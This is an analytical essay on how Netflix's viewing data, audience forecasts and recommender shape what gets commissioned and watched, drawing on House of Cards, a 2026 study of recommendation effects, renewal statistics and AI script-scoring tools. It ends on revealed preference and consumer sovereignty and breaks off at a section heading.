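# When a system's predictions decide what options will exist: streaming, curation and the preferences they help create

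## From a forecast of the audience to the next catalogue

Streaming services record what each subscriber plays and use this to estimate how many people would watch a programme that nobody has made yet, which helps them decide whether to pay for it. *House of Cards*, an American political drama that Netflix released on 1 February 2013, is the usual example of a programme funded because of such a forecast. What subscribers watch then informs the next estimate, and it may also change what they like. A service can therefore end up satisfying tastes it helped create, and it is not obvious how much that benefits subscribers.

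### What Netflix bought and what it knew

In March 2011 Netflix committed to at least 26 episodes of its first original show, which Copeland took to mean two seasons (*Netflix buys its first original show, starring Kevin Spacey*, 2011). American networks usually pay for a pilot, a single trial episode, and show it to a test audience before they order more, but Netflix skipped that step. Ted Sarandos, who ran its programming, said in the Carsey-Wolf Center's *Interview Ted Sarandos* (2018) that the company won the director David Fincher by promising two seasons, which nobody else would do at the time.

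The price usually given is $100 million. Sarandos would not discuss budgets when the series came out, but about two years later Dave Hastings, then Netflix's director of product analytics, spoke of "a $100 million investment" at a conference, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Data Analytics Is Shaping What You Watch*. The decision felt risky to Sarandos, who recalled telling his wife that it was "fireable", as Bloomberg reported in *Netflix's Sarandos Worried 'House of Cards' Would Get Him Fired* (2024).

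World Screen's *Ted Sarandos* (2013), an interview he gave after the launch, has the fullest account of what Netflix knew about its viewers. The company could see that a sizeable group of subscribers liked *Fight Club*, *Se7en*, *The Social Network* and *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*. Fincher directed all four, but the films are very different, and Sarandos doubted that these viewers thought of themselves as Fincher fans. Netflix could also identify fans of the actors Kevin Spacey and Robin Wright, of political thrillers, and of the original 1990 British series. Together, these groups made the company confident that a big audience existed, provided the show was any good. Sarandos called the method "demand forecasting" in Next TV's *Sarandos Says Netflix Knew 'House of Cards' Was a Hit*.

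Netflix had given its investors a plainer account two years earlier. Its *Letter to Shareholders* (2011) described the purchase as a test of a new kind of licence, using a small part of the company's budget. The letter cited the popularity of the British original and of serialised drama in general, and in that passage it mentioned neither Fincher nor Spacey. Netflix would consider the series a success if the fee was in line with what it paid for equally popular programmes. Sarandos gave World Screen other motives that had little to do with the number of fans. He wanted a purchase large enough to impress Hollywood, and he worried that the networks were giving up on heavily serialised drama, which would leave Netflix with none to license.

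### Did data choose the show?

Journalists made a stronger claim. Andrew Leonard, in Salon in 2013, attributed the purchase directly to data analysis and warned that companies with such data would come to steer their viewers. Tryon (2015), in *Building on a House of Cards*, thinks Leonard overstated the case, and borrows a point from Havens (2014), in *Media Programming in an Era of Big Data*. Netflix did not produce the first season but bought the rights to an existing property, and its programmers made that purchase based on their own reading of the data. Marx (2015), in *Industry Lore and Algorithmic Programming on Netflix*, makes a similar argument about the whole business. Television executives have always relied on rules of thumb and flawed ratings. In this view, viewing data is a newer and more precise kind of lore, and Sarandos has the final say, much as a network head would.

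In *Netflix & Big Data*, the media scholar Karin van Es (2022) traces the strong version of the story, in which analytics conceived a show, largely to Netflix itself. Sarandos told interviewers that the series was "generated by algorithm", and much of the press repeated this uncritically. In 2015 he reportedly said the company's decisions were 70 per cent data and 30 per cent judgement. By 2018 the proportions were 70 per cent gut and 30 per cent data. Van Es connects the reversal to a change in public mood, as algorithms became less appealing and Netflix began to present itself as an entertainment company. Hastings, the analytics director, had already dismissed the story as "urban legend".

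These doubts are well founded, but they do not refute the weaker claim. Knowledge at Wharton reports that, in the same talk, Hastings said nobody makes an investment of that size without a great deal of analysis, and added that Netflix had "a whole catalogue of things we did not make". Another company, Media Rights Capital, produced the series, but Netflix commissioned it by paying for episodes that did not yet exist. Sarandos described the sale to Netflix as "the economic driver of those shows being made". Outsiders cannot find out how much the forecast influenced the decision, or whether Netflix would have bought the series without it. *Exploring Netflix myths* (2024) complains that video services release too little data for anyone to check such claims.

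Even if forecasts carry only modest weight, they will gradually shift the catalogue towards titles predicted to do well, as long as they change some decisions each year.

### The loop

The *House of Cards* case has six steps, and the last leads back to the start.

1. **Viewing data.** Netflix logs what people watch to the minute, on which device, in how many sittings, and what else they finish or rate highly.
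2. **Forecast.** Analysts estimate the audience for a possible programme. (Netflix has since built more elaborate models for this.)
3. **Commissioning.** Executives decide which programmes to pay for, with the forecast as one input.
4. **Curation.** The service selects and orders what each subscriber sees. Fincher oversaw seven trailers for *House of Cards*, and Netflix matched them to what each subscriber was already watching.
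5. **Viewing.** People choose from what exists and what they can find, which together make up their option set.
6. **New data.** Those choices enter the log.

When the second season came out in February 2014, Netflix engineers stayed up to track who was watching. Treu (2014) noted in *While you watch Netflix, Netflix watches you* that this information would help the company decide what to finance next. Netflix still described its method this way in 2025, when co-chief executive Greg Peters said it would expand into video podcasts as it had into other categories, "based on demand signals that we get from our members", as quoted in TheWrap's *Netflix Q3 Revenue Climbs 17.2% to $11.5 Billion*.

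A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, does most of the curation. It uses a person's history to score every title in the catalogue, typically by estimating how likely that person is to play it and keep watching. It then puts the highest-scoring titles where the person will see them first. The estimates are based partly on what other people watch. If subscribers with a history like yours mostly finished a certain series, that series moves up your screen. The recommender also uses descriptions of the titles, and at Netflix people write these by watching and tagging each title. The picture used to advertise a title can also be personalized. Van Es suggests that Netflix might advertise *Good Will Hunting* with a kiss to a lover of romantic comedies and with a shot of Robin Williams to other comedy fans.

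A recommender can only rank the titles in its catalogue. Marx points out that Netflix's library is finite and quotes Neil Hunt, then its product chief, on how the work is divided between buyers, who acquire the titles, and engineers, who get the most out of those purchases by "putting the right stuff in front of the right people".

How much this ordering matters is in dispute. Netflix staff reported in 2016 that 80 per cent of viewing began with a recommendation. But when Mattias Frey surveyed 2,123 adults in Britain and 1,300 in the United States for his book *Netflix Recommends*, word of mouth was by far the most influential source of recommendations, according to a review by Penning. The two findings are compatible, because someone who hears about a series from a friend, opens the app and clicks on the picture at the top of the screen would count towards both. The 80 per cent figure describes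 where people clicked, and many of them might have looked for the same programme anyway.

### What engagement measures

"Engagement" means how much, and how intensively, people use a service. Netflix's basic unit is the hour watched, and its subscribers watched more than 97 billion hours in six months, according to its *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026). To compare titles of different lengths, the company divides the hours watched by the running time and calls the result "views", so a two-hour film watched for 200 million hours has 100 million views. Two people who each stopped halfway would together count as one view, although Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* states that views track closely with the number of people who finish.

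Netflix distinguishes between hours watched and value. In its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), it called engagement "one proxy" for the health of the business and conceded that some viewing counts for more than other viewing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix co-CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*, Peters said that some hours of television change a viewer's life and others "probably didn't matter that much". He also said that the company had spent more than a decade trying to quantify that difference and had found it very hard.

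The difficulty comes partly from the difference between a choice and a preference. A choice is made on a certain evening from the options on the screen, while a preference is a lasting ranking that can include things that were never on offer. Choices are evidence about preferences, but people also choose because they are tired, because everyone at work is talking about a show, or because someone else is holding the remote. Tryon remarks that choosing to watch something doesn't mean endorsing it, and describes looking for personal recommendations on an account full of titles that teenage stepchildren had picked or that had been put on to occupy a toddler. The account's log therefore contained rather little information about Tryon's own preferences.

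### Two channels, one set of figures

A forecast can change later choices by two routes. In the supply channel, it changes what gets made. If Netflix passes over a courtroom comedy, nobody watches it, whether or not anyone's taste changes. In the taste channel, the forecast changes what people like. Someone with no interest in politics might watch *House of Cards* because it is available and well advertised, then look for similar shows a year later. Curation can also change choices without changing the catalogue or anyone's taste, because people tend to take what is in front of them.

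Netflix's results contain an example of the supply channel. In the second half of 2025, viewing of its original programmes rose by 9 per cent, while viewing of the rest of the catalogue fell. Netflix attributed the fall mainly to a smaller supply of licensed programmes, after unusually heavy licensing in 2023 and 2024 that resulted from the Hollywood writers' strike. Someone who saw only the viewing hours might conclude that subscribers were turning towards originals.

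Other changes in viewing are harder to interpret because the totals don't show why people watched. Netflix reports that the fourth season of *Bridgerton* nearly tripled viewing of every earlier season compared with the previous six months. Some of those viewers must have been newcomers starting from the beginning, and others fans refreshing their memories. Some may have come to like costume drama as they watched, and others may have clicked because the title was all over the home screen.

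An invented case makes the problem plainer. A service has one political thriller, which takes a tenth of all viewing, and nearly everyone who starts it finishes it. The service commissions three more and puts them at the top of the screen. The next year thrillers take 40 per cent. At least three histories would leave this record:

- Subscribers liked thrillers best all along, and in the first year they ran out.
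- They had no special liking for thrillers until the first one gave it to them.
- They have no special liking for thrillers now, and watch whatever is at the top.

In the first history, the service gave people something they already wanted. In the second, it helped create that desire, and in the third, people barely have the desire at all. The service can't use its log to tell these histories apart, because the log doesn't show what people would have picked in the first year from a screen with four thrillers on it, or what they would pick today if the service shuffled the order.

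Netflix constantly runs A/B tests, in which it shows different versions of the service to different groups of subscribers and compares what they do. These tests can show how much the order of titles on the screen affects what people choose. Finding out whether their tastes had changed would take a different test, in which only one group was steered towards thrillers and both groups were later offered the same menu.

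Targeting makes the figures even harder to interpret. Sarandos told the Next TV audience that Netflix had done nothing to put *House of Cards* in front of people who were going to hate it, so its forecast about them went largely untested. Some of those subscribers might have loved the series, but in the data they look much like those who would have switched it off.

None of this is peculiar to streaming in its parts. Publishers and broadcasters have always guessed at audiences and influenced taste, and nobody's preferences come from nowhere. But here one company makes the forecast, pays for the programme, arranges the screen and keeps the count, and it then takes the count as a sign of what people want. If the system helped to make both the option set and the taste, in what sense does satisfying the taste serve the person? There are four main answers:

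- The service serves people when it gives them what they choose, wherever the taste came from.
- A forecast that helped to bring about the viewing it predicted is no evidence of service, a view that draws on the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change the thing they predict once somebody acts on them.
- It depends on how the taste was formed, and on whether the person would accept that process on learning about it.
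- What matters is the range of options that people have, more than how well any one option fits their present taste.

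## How streaming services forecast and choose what to make

Most first-hand public information about Netflix's forecasts comes from a 2017 set of slides, a 2020 company blog post and a 2026 research paper. The forecasts become more elaborate with each document, and all of them rely on records of what people watched.

### Value divided by cost

In *Data Science + Content* (2017), Todd Holloway, then Netflix's director of content science and algorithms, told an industry audience how the company compared possible purchases. It used a measure called "content efficiency", which is value divided by cost, so a title with a small audience can score well if it is cheap. For example, a fantasy series that Netflix valued at $120 million and expected to cost $100 million would score 1.2, while a stand-up special worth $9 million that cost $3 million would score 3.

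For a programme that already exists and is available to license, analysts begin with facts that might predict demand. Holloway's examples were:

- how the title did on Netflix, if Netflix had licensed it before
- how similar titles did on Netflix
- broadcast ratings and cinema ticket sales
- the talent involved
- reviews and awards

A model uses these inputs to make a prediction. Buyers adjust it for their own judgement and the terms of the deal, and if the title still looks efficient, they buy it.

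Holloway called original programmes a harder problem because they have no box office or reviews yet, the script may change, and the result varies with the talent and the budget. Analysts worked around this by finding comparable titles. Given the script of *House of Cards*, they would look for similar existing titles and see what else those titles' viewers watched. Another slide read, "What's like Twister meets Shark Week?"

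Nearly every input on the list records how earlier titles performed, and a title's performance on Netflix depends partly on where it appears on the screen. The slides don't explain how Netflix in 2017 separated a title's appeal from its placement.

### From comparable titles to learned representations

By 2020 Netflix had a more systematic way to find comparable titles. Its *Supporting Content Decision Makers With Machine Learning* (2020) calls commissioning "a creative decision" in which executives weigh the quality of the story, the mood of the times, relationships with talent, and the make-up and size of the audience. Data scientists help them identify which existing titles are comparable and in what ways, and estimate how large an audience to expect and in which regions.

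Executives had always answered these questions by looking at a handful of comparable titles and their ratings or box office. Netflix's models draw on a much larger set of past titles and are meant to isolate the parts of each one that matter for the new project, such as a theme. *Netflix Audiences Emerge From Shadows* (Marich, 2022) quotes the post's explanation of the method. Data scientists first train a model on a large set of past titles, using genre, running time, and expert-written tags or plot summaries. From the trained model, they then extract a list of numbers for each title, called an embedding. Titles with similar embeddings are similar in ways that mattered for the task the model was trained on. The data scientists then feed the embeddings into other models to answer the executives' questions for a smaller set of titles.

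Engineers call this transfer learning, because what a model learns on one task helps with another. It suits commissioning because people can tag a pitch and summarise its plot before it has a viewing record. The method is less useful for a pitch that resembles nothing in the catalogue, and according to the post, executives consult comparable titles "if they exist".

Regional forecasts can also have effects long before a release. If Netflix expects a show to do well in a region, it might prepare the dubbing early, as Ubergizmo (2020) pointed out. The dubbing would then enlarge the audience there and make the forecast look more accurate than if the company had ignored it.

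Netflix has since built a model, MediaFM, that represents titles without human tags. According to a company description that Ftrain reproduces, it learns shot by shot from the video, audio and text of titles in the catalogue. Its listed uses are recommending newly launched titles, making artwork and trailers, and internal analysis. It can't assess a pitch because it works on footage.

### Separating appeal from placement

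*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of Netflix's viewing comes from the titles and how much from the recommendations, a problem the 2017 slides left open. It uses the records of about two million American subscribers over 35 days in February and March 2025, when the catalogue held roughly 7,000 titles. Its model treats each day as one choice, in which a subscriber watches either one title or nothing on Netflix. If someone watched several titles in a day, the model counts only one, picked at random.

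The model gives every title a score for every subscriber on every day. Economists call this score "utility":

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it}B_j^{\top} + \sum_{r}\beta_{jr}\,\mathbb{1}\{j \in C_{irt}\} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $i$ is the subscriber, $j$ the title and $t$ the day. $B_j$ is a list of numbers describing the title's features, and $A_{it}$ is a matching list of how much the subscriber cares about each feature that day. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives what the paper calls intrinsic preference.

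The middle term is the recommendation bonus. The index $r$ covers three parts of the home screen: the large "billboard" at the top, the 25 most prominent titles and the 100 most prominent. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the title appeared in that part of this subscriber's screen and 0 otherwise, so the bonus $\beta_{jr}$ applies only where the service displayed the title. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, is random and covers everything else about that evening.

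Write $v_{ijt}$ for the score without its random part. The probability that the subscriber picks title $j$ is then

$$\Pr(i \text{ picks } j) = \frac{e^{v_{ijt}}}{1+\sum_k e^{v_{ikt}}}$$

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. A bonus of 1.1, to invent a figure, would multiply a title's odds by about three.

The model learns the descriptions $B_j$ from who watches what, not from anything Netflix staff wrote, because genre and cast have always predicted film audiences badly. The results look sensible. The titles closest to the dating show *Love Is Blind* include its British version and *Married at First Sight*. The model works out each subscriber's taste, $A_{it}$, from the titles they have already watched, rather than storing a fixed taste for each person, and it gives some of those titles more weight than others.

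A good recommender shows thrillers to people who would have watched them anyway, which makes it hard to measure how much the recommendation itself affects viewing. To get around this, Zielnicki and colleagues used the small random variations that Netflix puts into its recommendations to learn from the results. Among subscribers with similar profiles in the recommender, some see a title and others don't, and the researchers treated that difference as random.

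They checked the model with a five-week experiment on eight groups of about a million subscribers. Each group had an assigned category, such as scripted shows, films or titles in a certain language, and Netflix replaced some recommendations outside the category with recommendations inside it. When a title loses viewers because it gets less exposure, some of them move to other titles and some watch nothing. The share that goes to each alternative is a diversion ratio, and the experiment measured these ratios directly. The researchers then fitted the model to subscribers outside the eight groups and used it to predict the same ratios. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured values and explained 73 per cent of their variation.

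The model could easily have failed that test, but the test measures how people switch between titles over a few weeks and provides little evidence about whether their tastes change over years.

### What the recommendations add

The researchers used the model to simulate Netflix with three different recommenders: random titles, the most popular titles for everybody, and matrix factorization, which was the state of the art at Netflix around 2015. The changes below are relative to the current system.

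| Recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing (HHI) | Inequality between titles (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

"Engagement" here means the probability that a subscriber watches anything on a given day, a narrower meaning than in Netflix's public reports. A fall of 16 per cent therefore means fewer days with any viewing, but not necessarily 16 per cent fewer hours. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, and it rises as viewing concentrates on fewer titles. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are.

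In these simulations, the current recommender gets far more viewing than random recommendations while spreading it almost as widely. Both of the other systems would concentrate viewing on far fewer titles. Findings on diversity at other services are more mixed. The 4 per cent figure deserves some caution because the researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization. But they think the losses are probably underestimates, because subscribers have learned to trust the current recommendations and would trust worse ones less.

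If random recommendations would reduce engagement by only 16 per cent, most of the viewing that reportedly starts with a recommendation (80 per cent of the Netflix total) would have happened anyway, though often with a different title. Subscribers in the simulation still get a full screen of recommendations, so it doesn't show what would happen with none.

Zielnicki and colleagues also broke down the advantage that a recommended title enjoys. They compared the people to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average subscriber who doesn't see it recommended, and split the difference in their chances of watching into three parts:

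- **Selection**, 51.3 per cent: the people Netflix picks were more likely to watch the title in the first place.
- **Exposure**, 6.8 per cent: a recommendation raises anybody's chance of watching.
- **Targeting**, 41.9 per cent: a recommendation raises the chance more among the people Netflix picks than among others.

In an invented example, an average subscriber has a 1 per cent chance of watching a certain crime series tonight, or 3 per cent if the service recommends it. A crime fan has a 5 per cent chance, or 14 per cent with a recommendation. A fan who gets the recommendation is therefore 13 percentage points more likely to watch than an average subscriber who doesn't. Selection accounts for 4 of those points, because the fan was already more likely to watch (5 minus 1). Exposure accounts for 2, the amount a recommendation adds for the average subscriber (3 minus 1). Targeting accounts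 for the other 7, because the recommendation raises the fan's chance by 9 points instead of 2.

In that example the recommendation roughly triples the odds for both people, and the paper's model works the same way. The bonus for a title is identical for everyone, and people respond differently only because their intrinsic preferences and menus differ. The large share for targeting therefore depends partly on the model's design. It doesn't show that fans are more suggestible than others, and the paper notes that the model can't capture differences in suggestibility.

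Although exposure is a small part of the total, showing a typical recommended title to an average subscriber roughly triples the chance that they will watch it. Exposure accounts for most of the difference under random recommendations, while the three parts are about equal under matrix factorization.

Targeting helps moderately popular titles most, because huge hits appeal to nearly everyone and the most obscure titles may have too few potential fans for the system to find. Guy Aridor, a co-author, says in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) that a service can't make and buy a lot of titles "unless you can target them effectively". If that is right, the recommender affects what is worth making as well as what people find. A medium-sized drama that would lose money on a service with poor recommendations might pay for itself on one with good ones.

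### The audience a new title would add

A title's total audience exaggerates what it is worth to a service, because many of its viewers would have watched something else there. The incremental audience leaves those people out. If a million people watch a new comedy on Friday and 700,000 of them would otherwise have watched another Netflix title, the comedy adds 300,000. Zielnicki and colleagues define this for a set of new titles $M_n$ and an existing catalogue $M$ as

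$$\text{Incrementality}(M_n) = \sum_i \Big[\text{Engagement}_{it}(M_n \cup M) - \text{Engagement}_{it}(M)\Big]$$

The calculation takes each subscriber's estimated probability of watching anything on the service with the new titles, subtracts the estimated probability without them, and adds up the differences. For a title already in the catalogue, it compares the current service with the service without that title.

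A commissioner who followed this measure might pass over a popular kind of show for a modest series that could add more by reaching people who currently find nothing to watch. A fourth political thriller, for example, might draw a large audience but add little if nearly all its viewers came from the other three.

The main model can't predict viewing for new titles, because it learns a title's description from the people who watch it. For these, the researchers used embeddings that Netflix builds beforehand from human tags, cast and genre. To test this approach, they held back the learned descriptions of some titles and predicted their viewing from these embeddings alone. The predictions explained 64 per cent of the variation in the titles' shares of viewing, compared with 96 per cent for titles the model had trained on. The result is encouraging for a method that uses no information about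 how a title was received, but relying on it could still lead to expensive mistakes. The test also included only finished titles already on the service, which are easier to tag accurately than a pitch.

Aridor told Kellogg Insight that a medium-sized title sometimes reaches the right people, who talk about it online and draw in more and more viewers, but that this is "very rare, and it's very hard to predict". *KPop Demon Hunters*, which Netflix has called its most popular film ever, had only a small cinema release at first.

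To estimate what a new title would add, the researchers also have to guess whom Netflix would recommend it to. They assume that Netflix is more likely to show subscribers the titles with higher predicted scores for them. The audience forecast therefore includes a forecast of what Netflix will recommend. If Netflix then promotes the title to the predicted fans, it helps create the audience that justified the purchase.

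The paper mentions choosing the catalogue and scheduling releases as uses for these estimates, but omits the estimates because they are confidential. It doesn't state whether commissioning executives use this model.

### Taste inferred from a watch history

The study comes closer than any other public work on Netflix to separating what people want from what the service shows them. But it removes only the effect of current recommendations. The model estimates a subscriber's "intrinsic" taste from the titles that person has watched, and earlier recommendations helped determine those choices.

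Suppose two sisters have the same tastes, but in January Netflix happens to fill one sister's screen with Korean dramas and shows the other baking shows. The first sister watches six of the dramas, and in June the model estimates from her viewing history that she strongly prefers Korean drama. An analyst who removed the effect of June's recommendations from the model would still find that preference and would count it as the sister's own. The model would estimate a different "intrinsic" taste for the other sister.

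As with the thrillers on the invented service, we can't tell from her viewing history whether the dramas changed what she likes or only let her show it. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, but Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences develop than in separating the two explanations. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a forecast of what she will watch in July can be accurate under either explanation, but it doesn't settle whether Netflix created her taste or catered to one she already had.

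So earlier recommendations may have caused some unknown part of the 51.3 per cent that the paper attributes to selection. The simulations have the same problem. They replace the recommender but keep the subscriber histories and the catalogue that developed while Netflix was using the present one. After ten years of popularity-based recommendations, people would have different histories and Netflix would probably have bought different programmes, so the loss might be larger or smaller than 12 per cent.

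The researchers also decline to draw precise conclusions about how much viewers benefit, though they think that subscribers who stay longer are probably better off. Their bonus combines several effects of a recommendation, which have different implications for viewers' welfare. For example, a recommendation may alert someone to a title they had never heard of, or it may signal that the title will suit them. The formula's "utility" is a score that predicts choices, so a higher score after a recommendation does not necessarily mean that the viewer is better off.

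Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. Netflix would welcome the finding that its current recommender beats the alternatives, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis without its data. The randomized experiment is still a good reason to believe the results on switching between titles, but no comparable check supports treating the model's "intrinsic" preferences as tastes that Netflix had no part in shaping.

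### How much the forecasts decide

Netflix executives usually say that people make the decisions. Holloway's slides attribute every decision to "experienced creatives". Cindy Holland, then vice-president of original content, told a conference in Jerusalem that "humans are making the decisions about what we choose to invest in", according to TBI Vision's *Netflix*. Dozens of people at the company could approve a programme.

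These are first-hand statements, but they come from people with an interest in reassuring writers and directors. Holland also describes a fairly large role for the "projection model", which helps to "set parameters", estimates the size of the audience and indicates how much Netflix might want to invest. An executive who loves a script but gets a low estimate may still approve it, but on a budget too small to make the show. The forecast would then have determined the outcome even though people made every decision.

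Internal figures from 2021 suggest that Netflix was still using the ratio from Holloway's slides. Lucas Shaw published them at Bloomberg during a controversy over a special by the comedian Dave Chappelle, and Moore's *How Does Netflix Decide Whether to Renew or Cancel a Show?* summarises them. *Squid Game*, the South Korean survival drama, cost $21.4 million and had an "impact value" of nearly $900 million. Its "efficiency score" was 41.7, which is about the value divided by the cost. Chappelle's special scored only 0.8 on efficiency, with an impact value of $19.4 million, so Netflix seems to have valued it at less than it cost. Bo Burnham's *Inside* had a slightly smaller adjusted audience than Chappelle's special but an efficiency score of 2.8. Shaw reported that a viewer could count for more if they were new to Netflix or seldom watched it, which fits the idea of an incremental audience.

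These scores are Netflix's measurements of programmes after their release. Moore's view that higher scores improve the chances of renewal is a plausible inference.

### Renewals and cancellations

The influence of data is easiest to look for in renewals, because the service has real viewing figures for the first season and the public can see the decision. Holland said that Netflix generally judges a programme's success by its first 28 days.

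Completion, the share of people who start a season and finish it, seems to matter a good deal. The best direct testimony comes from the showrunner of *First Kill*, a vampire series that Netflix cancelled after one season, who named completion as a main reason and also blamed the marketing. Digital i, an outside analytics company based in Britain, estimated for Moore that under 45 per cent of viewers who began the series finished it, against about 75 per cent for the teenage romance *Heartstopper*. A Digital i representative said that a rate below 50 per cent "almost always leads to cancellation". Netflix has not confirmed such a threshold.

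A series may have a low completion rate because viewers found it poor, or because the service promoted it to the wrong people, who started it and gave up. In the second case, the rate partly reflects Netflix's targeting, and the showrunner's two explanations, completion and marketing, may be the same explanation.

Viewing figures alone don't explain which shows get renewed. In *Netflix Cancels One in Five Shows*, Durand tracked every scripted American series that Netflix has released since 2016. Of the 23 new series in 2025, Netflix renewed nine and cancelled six, and the other eight were limited series with a planned ending. The cancelled shows had middling audiences, and some shows with smaller audiences survived. *FUBAR* ended after its second season lost 76 per cent of the first season's audience, but *The Night Agent* continued despite large declines. Durand suspects that the military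 drama *Boots*, which had respectable figures, was cancelled for political reasons after the Pentagon criticised it. That is speculation, but Netflix can have many motives that outsiders can't see.

Netflix renewed 75 to 80 per cent of its new American series in 2016 and 2017, but only 23 per cent in 2022, the year it first lost subscribers. Since then it has renewed 40 to 45 per cent. Part of the long-term decline comes from the growth of limited series, which rose from 7 per cent of new releases in 2016 to 35 or 40 per cent recently.

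Comparisons across services don't support Netflix's reputation for cancelling shows quickly. Luminate's *How Streaming Series Cancellations Have Changed Post-Peak TV* (2025) counted 55 cancelled series at Netflix, the most of any service, but Netflix also releases more than twice as many series as its nearest competitor. Netflix cancelled 19 per cent of the series it released in 2023. Amazon's Prime Video cancelled 14 per cent, while Disney+, Apple TV+ and Paramount+ all exceeded 40 per cent at some point between 2023 and 2025. The newest figures are provisional because services sometimes go months or years without either renewing or cancelling a series.

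A service could have a low cancellation rate because it forecasts well, makes more limited series or gives programmes more time, so Netflix's low rate doesn't show that its forecasts are better. Cancellation rates also cover only programmes that were made, while forecasts probably have their greatest effect on the proposals that executives turn down, which leave no public trace.

### Cheaper production, more versions and scored scripts

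Generative AI is starting to change the cost side of the ratio. Netflix's partners used it in about 300 titles in the first half of 2026, mostly in post-production, according to *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026). Ted Sarandos said the AI-enhanced footage in that documentary, *The American Experiment*, took half the time and half the money. Other productions used the tools for crowds and battle scenes, some of which they could not otherwise have afforded. Netflix also bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's film technology company, in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million. In a letter to shareholders, Netflix said the use of AI extends from conception to release, according to Dark Horizons' *Netflix Used AI On 300 Programs In 2026* (2026).

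If the cost of a whole programme fell by half, its efficiency would double, and Netflix could justify making it for half the predicted audience. Savings on 17 minutes of a five-part series are much smaller. Sarandos expects the company to spend the savings on more programmes, on top of a content budget that could reach $20 billion in 2026. From 2027, Netflix will publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice, which will make the results harder for outsiders to follow.

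In March 2026 David Ellison, whose company Skydance controls Paramount, told a finance conference that AI could let a studio make a film "15 times, 20 times", show the versions to audiences and learn from their reactions. Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison's AI Plan*, expects the company to use AI first in the back office, so this is still an ambition.

Studios have tested films and pilots for decades, and Netflix has a panel called the Preview Club. Marich reports that members' reactions led Netflix to stress the comedy in its marketing of *Don't Look Up*, and that the company planned to expand the panel from 2,000 subscribers to 10,000. Ellison's version would go further, because the audience would compare finished alternatives that otherwise would never exist. Their reactions would supply some of the evidence missing from a viewing log. Still, all twenty versions would come from a project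 that somebody had already chosen, and a test screening records people's immediate reactions, so it would miss a film they came to love later.

Software that predicts a film's audience from its script existed before generative AI. Huddleston (2017), in *A Computer Is Deciding What Movies You're Going to Watch Next*, described Vault, an Israeli company that claimed to estimate a film's box office from its screenplay or trailer. Campo-Rembado and Oakley (2018), in *How 20th Century Fox uses ML to predict a movie audience*, presented the studio's own attempt to match stories with audiences. Warner Bros. adopted a box-office predictor from Cinelytic, according to *Forecasting Blockbusters*. Cinelytic later released Callaia, a tool that reads scripts. The company argues that such a tool could help more scripts get considered, because many now reach decision-makers only if a famous name is attached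 (MIT Technology Review, 2024).

The newest entrant, Quilty, launched in February 2026. For $49.99, it analyses a script in as little as four minutes and scores its story, commercial prospects, cultural resonance and ease of production, according to TheWrap's *This AI Tool Promises to Analyze Film and TV Scripts*. Its founders present it as an aid to human decisions.

TheWrap then tested Quilty on the scripts of four films that had already been released. *Christy*, a boxing drama that grossed $2.3 million on a budget of $15 million, scored highest, with 71. *Barbie*, which grossed $1.44 billion, got 70, *Sinners* 69 and *Die Hard* 63. Even on commercial prospects alone, *Christy* scored 61 and *Barbie* 57. These results give no reason to trust Quilty's scores, but four scripts that journalists picked without a method can't establish how accurate the tool is. Quilty also assessed the scripts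 as if the films would come out in 2027 or 2028, which put *Die Hard*, a thriller from 1988, at a disadvantage.

Producers have begun to use them all the same. *Quilty, Giovanni Entertainment Strike Preferred-Look Deal* reported that Giovanni Entertainment, a small production company, agreed to take a preferred look at five of the top screenplays on Quilty's leaderboard, which then listed about a dozen. Quilty also offers feedback to writers who want to make their work more marketable. A writer who revises a script to raise its score changes what producers can choose from before any producer has read it.

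## The view that a service serves people when it gives them what they choose

Many economists would judge a streaming service by what its subscribers choose, regardless of where their tastes came from. Under this principle, which they call consumer sovereignty, consumers' choices should decide what gets made, and a producer serves people by supplying what they choose. By this standard, Netflix served the subscribers who watched *House of Cards* over everything else they could have done that evening, even if they had picked up their taste for political drama from Netflix.

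Defenders of this view don't need to claim that people always choose well, only that nobody else is likely to choose better for them. A viewer knows how tired she is and what made her laugh last week, and it is her own evening that is wasted if she chooses badly. Anyone who discounts her choice because of what shaped her taste must substitute somebody else's judgement, and that person's tastes were shaped by outside influences too. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that arguments against other people's wants tend to end in coercion, with people forced to spend their income on whatever the critic approves of.

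### What a choice reveals

Economists usually infer preferences from behaviour, a method called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If someone picks a thriller when a baking show was also on the screen, she has revealed that she prefers the thriller. Write $c(S)$ for what a person picks from an option set $S$. Then

$$x = c(S),\quad y \in S,\quad y \neq x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \text{ is revealed preferred to } y$$

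The theory adds a consistency test called the weak axiom, which requires that someone who has revealed a preference for $x$ over $y$ never pick $y$ from a set that also contains $x$. A viewer who picks the thriller on Monday and the baking show on Tuesday, when both are available each night, fails the test.

Economists can use people's choices to rank options without asking about their feelings. For a streaming service, the ranking covers only the titles that were on offer. If a viewer chooses a thriller over another title, her choice does not by itself show that the thriller was better for her.

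A flat subscription also makes each choice less informative. Someone who buys a cinema ticket shows that she expected the film to be worth the price. On a streaming service, another episode adds nothing to her bill, so pressing play shows only that it seemed better than her other uses of the next hour. The monthly payment is stronger evidence, but it applies to the whole catalogue rather than to any one title.

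The weak axiom also assumes that tastes stay the same. On the invented service where thrillers rose from 10 to 40 per cent of viewing, subscribers' tastes may have changed between the two years. If they did, their choices each year reflect a different ranking, and revealed preference gives us no way to decide which ranking the service ought to satisfy.

### Constant tastes and growing skill

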